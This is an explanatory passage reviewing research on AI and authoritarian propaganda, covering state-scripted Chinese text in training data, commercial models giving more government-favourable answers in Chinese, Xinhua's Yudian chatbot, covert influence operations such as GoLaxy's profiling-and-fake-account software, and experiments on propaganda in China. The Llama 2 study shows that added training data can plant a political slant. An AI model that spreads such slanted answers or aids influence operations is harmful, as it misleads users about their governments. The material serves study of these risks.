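Researchers compared CulturaX, a public training dataset with almost 190 million Chinese-language documents, with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying Xi Jinping's ideas. More than 3.1 million CulturaX documents, or 1.64 percent, shared enough five-word sequences with the state's texts to suggest copying. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came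 from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread to other parts of the web.

Waight and colleagues point out that 3.1 million is about 41 times the number of CulturaX documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is between copied passages and pages from a single site. They also searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way and found 12 times as many matches to the state's texts as to Wikipedia, which is a fairer comparison and still a large difference.

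Companies do not publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it in commercial models. The researchers gave the models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and checked whether they could supply the rest. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, so they had probably seen the state's wording in training.

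In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested how such text affects a model. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model trained on very little Chinese, using one of three kinds of document: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 percent of the model's Chinese-language answers to questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The other documents had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on the most scripted news answered that China was a democratic country.

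This is the only one of the six studies that changed a model's training data and measured the result, so it is the best evidence of cause and effect. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because the study added the propaganda at the end of training, when data tends to influence a model more. The 80 percent figure also measures only how often answers became more favourable, not by how much.

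In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which was which. On questions about China, the assistants rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. On other questions they did so 52.8 percent of the time, which is close to chance. When an AI model judged the answers, the larger Claude and GPT models showed a wider gap than the smaller ones. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions real users had asked about Xi or the Party.

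The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of its national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its language tended to favour its government, compared with their answers in English. The 37 include Vietnam and Turkmenistan but not China or Russia.

Waight and colleagues say that no single study is decisive and that each study's results have other possible explanations. For example, Chinese speakers might write more warmly about China than English speakers even without instructions from the state. The Llama experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because scripted news had more effect than other Chinese text. The researchers believe the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional, since the state wrote its propaganda for human readers, but they worry that governments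 will now start writing for the models. They have since repeated the memorisation, language and cross-country tests on newer models.

Claude and ChatGPT are not officially available in mainland China, so the slant mostly reaches Chinese speakers elsewhere, which is awkward for the essay's argument. The slant could matter more in smaller autocracies without models of their own, where people may ask an American chatbot political questions in a language whose web text comes largely from their government.

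### Xinhua Yudian

China's government has also commissioned its own chatbot. Reuters reported in June 2026, citing stock exchange filings, that Xinhuanet, part of the state news agency Xinhua, planned to spend more than 1.1 billion yuan (about $162 million) on an AI agent for studying and spreading Xi Jinping Thought. Xinhuanet said it would build the agent, called Xinhua Yudian, on Xinhua's "pure and clean" collection of texts. This gives the state more control than filtering the web does, but the agent also relies on general large-model technology.

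Xinhua launched it in Beijing on 26 June. According to Xinhua (2026), it can teach political theory, trace sources, recommend news, answer questions about the news, verify information, analyse issues and draft articles. It also offers subscriptions and notifications.

Many of these functions seem intended for people who already work with official language. The filings mention checking that government documents quote Xi correctly, which will help officials but is unlikely to persuade sceptics. Drafting may reach more people. In a sample of political requests to ChatGPT in Chinese, Waight and colleagues found that half asked for text for school essays or work tasks, while only 30 percent sought information or opinions. A state chatbot could put the Party's wording into a great deal of writing without having to persuade the people who use it.

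News recommendation comes closest to the personalised delivery in the plans that Thorne collected. Xinhua has not explained how Yudian chooses its recommendations or whether it builds profiles of its users.

Xinhua also gave no figures on use at the launch, and any such figures would be hard to interpret. Xuexi Qiangguo overtook WeChat to top Apple's Chinese app store soon after its release in 2019, according to Reuters, but Party organisations had pressed their members to use it. A government that can require people to open an app can solve the problem that made the chatbot advertisements on Meta fail, but people who are made to open it may not pay attention to it.

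There is much less evidence about what Russians see at home. In 2025 Zvezda, the Defence Ministry's television channel, launched a satirical programme with an AI-generated presenter and fake footage of foreign leaders. The programme confirms that Russian state media use generative AI on a domestic audience, which the essay's own Russian example did not, but it doesn't show whether viewers believe more of what they hear.

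### Operations that outsiders have found

Researchers know more about covert campaigns abroad. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet and began using OpenAI's technology to rewrite articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the newer articles about as persuasive as the old ones. This result agrees with the earlier GPT-3 experiment, and the study has the advantage of measuring a real operation.

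Daepp and colleagues (2025) interviewed people in Taiwan and India who make political content and people who try to counter it. They found that people used AI mainly to save effort, for instance in translating a message or turning text into video, rather than to deceive. AI also helped propagandists avoid detection. OpenAI's June 2026 report on misuse of its models by China-linked users found little or no sign that their campaigns had any effect.

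The most ambitious system on record belongs to GoLaxy, a Beijing company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described internal company documents about software that would collect social media data, profile individuals and write tailored posts for fake accounts. The documents mention work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, and files on more than a hundred members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied the account. Internal documents and sales material are better evidence of a company's aims than of its results, but the Hong Kong work is one of the few documented cases where the target was close to a domestic audience.

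The record contains more foreign than domestic operations partly because it relies on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which can see misuse only of their own services. They have sometimes detected domestic projects. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that users with apparent links to the Chinese government had asked ChatGPT to help plan tools for monitoring social media. But American companies cannot see what a propaganda office does with a Chinese model on its own servers. Developers of American open-weight models cannot see what users do with them either, as NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency, has pointed out.

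Domestic propaganda is also mostly legal and open where it happens. A newspaper that uses AI to write an editorial for the Party does not need fake accounts, so the usual methods for exposing influence operations would not detect it. The small number of reports of domestic AI propaganda is therefore weak evidence that it is rare.

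## Whether propaganda changes minds under authoritarian rule

Researchers have few documented cases of AI propaganda aimed at a government's own people, but political scientists have studied propaganda made by people for years, including in experiments in China with news segments, articles and short videos. These experiments are a better guide to how a domestic audience responds than persuasion experiments on Americans or Britons.

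A government can use propaganda to change what people believe, to show how strong the state is so that people comply whether or not they believe, or to draw attention away from trouble. Only the first aim comes close to what Drexel and Withers call brainwashing, and generative AI would not help equally with all three.

### Changing beliefs

Scholars distinguish "hard" propaganda, which is stiff and heavy-handed, from "soft" propaganda, which is entertaining and makes more credible claims. In *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, Mattingly and Yao (2022) showed more than 6,800 people in China real nationalist videos from television dramas, state-backed social media accounts and newscasts. The videos made viewers angrier and more hostile to foreign countries, and some of the hostility remained five to seven days later. Viewers were also more likely to sign a petition calling on Japan to apologise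 for its actions in the Second World War. But the videos did not change their opinion of the Chinese government's performance or their stated willingness to protest against it.

Governments sometimes reverse their policies and need the public to follow. In *How government-controlled media shifts policy attitudes through framing*, Pan, Shao and Xu tested whether state media can persuade people to do so. They made six two-minute segments in the style of Xinwen Lianbo, China's main television news programme. The 830 participants each watched one segment about reforming state-owned companies and one about China's dispute with the Philippines in the South China Sea. For each issue, two of the segments argued for very different positions the government had taken at different times, and the third gave only background.

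Pan and colleagues found that viewers moved towards whichever position they saw. The shift was about 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 3, or 15 percent of the scale's range, except for the segment that favoured cooperation with the Philippines, where it was 0.15 points. Viewers' earlier political leanings made little difference, and many of the effects lasted at least 48 hours. But the segments had no detectable effect on trust in the regime or on patriotism. A question with three possible answers is too coarse to compare closely with the 100-point scales in the AI experiments, but Chinese state television could evidently persuade people on such issues without AI.

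In both studies, propaganda changed opinions about foreign countries or particular policies but not about the regime itself, possibly because people can check claims about their own government against their own lives. Luo and Wang (2025), in *The Art of Storytelling in Authoritarian Regimes*, analysed Chinese social media posts about events such as the Shanghai lockdown and Russia's war in Ukraine. They found that official accounts had to acknowledge citizens' experience when citizens could verify a story, and had more freedom to manipulate the story when citizens could not. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because they studied what the state published rather than how readers reacted.

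Generative AI could make soft propaganda cheaper, since dramas and polished videos take money and skill. However, Mattingly and Yao chose videos that already had hundreds of thousands or millions of views, and producing more videos doesn't make each one popular. Zhang and Liu, in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, analysed seven million posts by 96 state-owned media accounts from 2009 to 2023 and found a sharp rise in soft propaganda. In their experiments, mixing propaganda with entertainment led people to disengage. More such content could easily worsen this disengagement, though better content might avoid it.

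Unlike a television drama, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. Using personal data would probably add less to its persuasiveness, judging by the small effect this had in the British experiments.

### Compliance without belief

Crude propaganda can be useful to a government even if people find it ridiculous. The political scientist Haifeng Huang argued in 2015 that it signals power, because only a powerful state can make everyone sit through it. Abandoned Footnotes' *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), a blog post about Huang's study, compares this with Trajan's Column in Rome, which impressed people by its size even though most of its carvings are too high up to make out.

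Huang studied students taking compulsory political education at a Chinese university. Only 8.0 percent said they studied even somewhat actively for these courses. Students who remembered more of the material were no more satisfied with the government, but they were less willing to take part in dissent and more likely to think the government strong. Huang compared students rather than running an experiment, and adjusted for academic standing, family income and Party membership. But Abandoned Footnotes suggests that the better students might have judged the government's strength more accurately.

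Huang's *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018) provides stronger evidence, from an experiment with 598 people. Some read a gushing poem to Xi Jinping by a Xinhua editor, some an editorial attacking an outspoken property tycoon, and others a report that 95 percent of overseas viewers had enjoyed state television's New Year gala. On average, these readers had a worse opinion of the country and more interest in moving abroad than people who read no propaganda. But they were also less willing to protest, by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the propaganda made the state safer as well as less popular, at least in the short run.

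AI-written text would probably add little to this kind of signal, and might even weaken it, because the signal depends on the state visibly commanding people and channels, and anyone can produce such text for almost nothing. Personalised messages are a possible exception. A message that refers to someone's private complaints would show that the state is watching, which might deter that person more than a slogan would. In the interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Rory Truex asked Jennifer Pan and Molly Roberts, two leading researchers on Chinese censorship, about messages timed to discourage a person from protesting. Roberts said studies of targeting had not found large effects, but that targeting might matter for a few very important people.

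People may also keep quiet because they think everyone else disagrees with them. In September 2023 the Chinese government invited comments on a proposed law against "harming national sentiments". During the comment period, Fisman, Li and Miao (2025), in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, ran an experiment with more than 2,000 people. They showed some participants one-minute nationalist videos from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and offered to pass on comments anonymously to the official website. In the control group, 11.4 percent wrote a critical comment. The videos reduced this share by 4.8 percentage points.

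Fisman and colleagues think the videos worked largely by changing what people believed about other people's views. In a follow-up experiment, they told participants how earlier participants had judged critics of the law, and the emotional version of the videos then had no more effect than the calm one. If they are right, cheap AI content may be most useful to an autocrat for making an opinion look popular, which thousands of fake accounts can do without persuading anyone that the opinion is correct.

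Propaganda does not reliably deter or persuade people when a government contradicts itself. AI can quickly rewrite the official position, but people may still remember the old one. *Twisted Tongue* examines propaganda after China abandoned its strict COVID controls. Hard propaganda in favour of reopening deterred protest less effectively because it strengthened the belief that protesters had been right, and inconsistent soft propaganda lowered people's opinion of the government's COVID response. Pan and colleagues had found that people would follow a change in the official position, but their participants saw only one side of each issue.

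### Distraction

The Chinese government also arranges for people, known as the "50-cent party", to post on social media under false identities. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, found that these posters mostly tried to distract people rather than argue with the government's critics. Many observers had assumed that they argued. According to Harvard Magazine's *Fake social media posts aim to distract*, the researchers used leaked emails between local government offices and the propaganda department of one county to identify nearly 44,000 fabricated posts from 2013 and 2014. From these they estimated that the government produced about 450 million posts a year across China, though that requires assumptions about how typical the county was.

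Cheap text is most obviously useful for distraction, which depends more on volume than persuasion does. But the savings may be modest. Harvard Magazine reports that the posters were mainly government employees writing in their spare time, with no evidence of extra pay. Automation could still make posts faster to produce and more varied, and fewer people would be able to leak emails. Roberts believes the work has already largely moved away from manual posting. Neither the leaked emails nor the estimate of volume shows how well the posts distracted anyone.

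### How far the AI experiments carry over

AI persuasion might work better in an autocracy because the audience hears fewer opposing arguments. Pan told Truex that she doubts the large effects in AI experiments will appear in real elections, where many parties use the same tools to compete for attention. An autocrat can remove much of that competition. Chatbots may make this easier, because people increasingly ask a few models their questions. Roberts compares this with the era when television had only a few channels, and notes that China can block ChatGPT and control the models most people use instead.

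An autocracy can also make people read things they would rather avoid, through schools, workplaces and study apps. Shen (2025), in *The effects of forced versus selective exposure to propaganda in China*, tested this in six survey experiments, each with about 800 people. One group had to read a propaganda article, another had to read something else, and a third could choose. The people who had a choice differed from those who had to read propaganda only because some of them avoided it. Shen could therefore estimate the effect on those avoiders:

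effect on avoiders = (average score with compulsory propaganda − average score with a choice) ÷ share who avoid propaganda

Compulsory propaganda raised support for the regime by an average of 0.171 points on an index of attitudes. Support rose by an estimated 0.460 points among people who would have avoided the propaganda, but did not rise among those who would have chosen it. Shen suggests that reluctant readers may persuade themselves that the article was worth reading. If the result holds up, a compulsory app could have more effect than the voluntary chatbots in Western experiments. But reading one article for a survey is very different from taking political courses for years, and most of the students Huang studied had found ways to ignore theirs.

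One reason to expect smaller effects is that support for official positions is often already high, which leaves less room to increase it. *Framing Foreign Aid* argues that Chinese official media boost public support for foreign aid with favourable arguments about jobs at home, global influence and moral responsibility. According to *Authoritarian Propaganda and Domestic Support for Foreign Aid*, repeated exposure has already led many citizens to associate aid with national benefit, which affects how much another message can persuade them. A new message may therefore have little effect even if earlier propaganda worked, and experiments that measure the effect of one more message can miss the effect of a lifetime of them. For generative AI, though, the effect of additional messages matters most.

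Many people also discount official sources. In a survey of 1,326 internet users in Beijing, *How Propaganda Moderates the Influence of Opinion Leaders on Social Media* (Huang, Wang and Shao, 2018) found that popular commentators could influence respondents' policy opinions only if respondents did not think the commentators were part of a propaganda campaign. An openly official chatbot such as Xinhua Yudian would face this problem, while a general-purpose chatbot with a hidden slant might avoid it. An autocrat also has to get people's attention, which Pan considers the main constraint however much text AI produces.

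AI propaganda seems fairly likely to change views on narrow policies and foreign affairs under authoritarian rule, since ordinary propaganda already does so in China. It is much less certain that AI could increase support for the regime itself. Shen's index did rise, but Mattingly and Yao found no change in views of the government's performance, and Pan and colleagues found none in trust in the regime.

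### Surveys when honesty is risky

Some of this disagreement may arise because opinion is hard to measure under a government that punishes dissent. People who distrust the authorities may be afraid to tell a researcher so. Random assignment solves part of the problem, because if two groups exaggerate their support equally, the difference between them stays the same. It does not help if the propaganda itself makes people more cautious. Someone who has just read a tribute to Xi may claim more trust in the government because the tribute is a reminder of who is in charge.

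This could account for part of Shen's result, as people who avoid propaganda may have more to hide. But it cannot fully explain the results of every study. Huang's participants expressed worse opinions of the country after reading propaganda, which frightened people would not be expected to do.

Researchers sometimes use a list experiment to give people more protection. They show one group a list of harmless statements and ask how many are true of them, without asking which ones. A second group sees the same list with one sensitive statement added, such as "I support the president". The estimate is a simple subtraction:

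share who agree with the sensitive statement = average count on the longer list − average count on the shorter list

If the averages were 2.7 and 2.1, for example, about 60 percent of people would agree with the sensitive statement. No individual has to reveal a view unless every statement or none of them applies. However, the harmless statements add random variation, so the method needs large samples, and a nervous person may still give a false number.

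Fisman and colleagues used a list design with 312 people to check whether participants thought the government would target individuals for dissent. They found no significant concern, but the method could easily miss moderate fear in a sample that small. Other researchers try to reduce the risk to participants. Huang sent participants to an anonymous survey on an American website and asked about protest using the code word "collective walk". Pan and colleagues avoided politically sensitive questions altogether. Avoiding these questions makes participants' answers more trustworthy, but it also means that researchers' most reliable measurements of opinion are on the subjects least threatening to a regime.

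### Whether AI could weaken autocrats

Fear also distorts the information governments have about what their people think. In 2022 Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that AI could mislead autocrats about their own subjects. In the interview with Truex, Roberts described a related argument by the political scientist Eddie Yang. A government that wants AI to recognise dangerous posts must train it on examples, but censorship and self-censorship make such examples scarce. The system may then fail in a crisis, when people suddenly start writing things that were not in its training data.

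Yang's argument concerns censorship, but it should apply to personalised propaganda too. Under the plans Thorne collected, a frightened critic who posts only approved opinions would look loyal and receive the wrong messages. Governments can partly correct for this by using information that people do not consciously censor, such as what they read or buy, so self-censorship probably makes targeting less accurate rather than useless.

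A more optimistic argument is that chatbots will tell people what the state forbids. The Wall Street Journal ran an editorial on this theme titled "AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism", according to Truex. But governments can censor models, and China does. Pan said that Chinese models clearly changed after the government's rules came out and now refuse questions on censored subjects. The censorship can be clumsy, which may annoy users, but it still keeps the forbidden information from them. While Pan was using DeepSeek to plan a trip to the Great Wall, the conversation reached Mao Zedong and the service deleted the entire chat, including the ticket prices.

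Open-weight models are harder to control. Pan points out that people can alter Chinese ones to remove political restrictions, so the openness that worried Drexel and Withers also gives citizens a way around censorship. But this takes skill and suitable hardware, and Roberts expects that most people in China will simply use DeepSeek. For now, censorship probably works on most users, but not on the determined minority who are often the government's main worry.

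### Counter-propaganda

The essay in The Hill also recommended that the United States and its allies invest in counter-propaganda inside autocracies. The experiment by Fisman and colleagues offers some encouragement, because it showed that people in China can respond to criticism of their government. They also tested Douyin videos that criticised the proposed law for its vague language and the power it gave officials. These raised the share of people who wrote critical comments by 6.6 points, slightly more than the nationalist videos had lowered it. Six months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect of either kind of video on willingness to comment, although few people answered the follow-up.

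Foreign governments may find it harder to produce persuasive messages. Domino Theory's *Chinese Messaging More Effective Than America's* describes an experiment in 19 countries in which people watched four Chinese state videos, four videos from US-funded broadcasters such as Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, or two of each. The Chinese videos were more effective. The participants came from many kinds of country, so the experiment is weak evidence about audiences in China or Russia, but it suggests that American money alone would not produce effective messages.

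The US government has moved away from the essay's advice. In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the agency that runs or funds these broadcasters to shrink to the minimum the law requires. AI could make translation and production cheaper for whatever outlets remain, but it would not get their work past censorship. The critical videos that Fisman and colleagues tested did not face this obstacle, because they were already circulating on a Chinese platform where censors had left them up.
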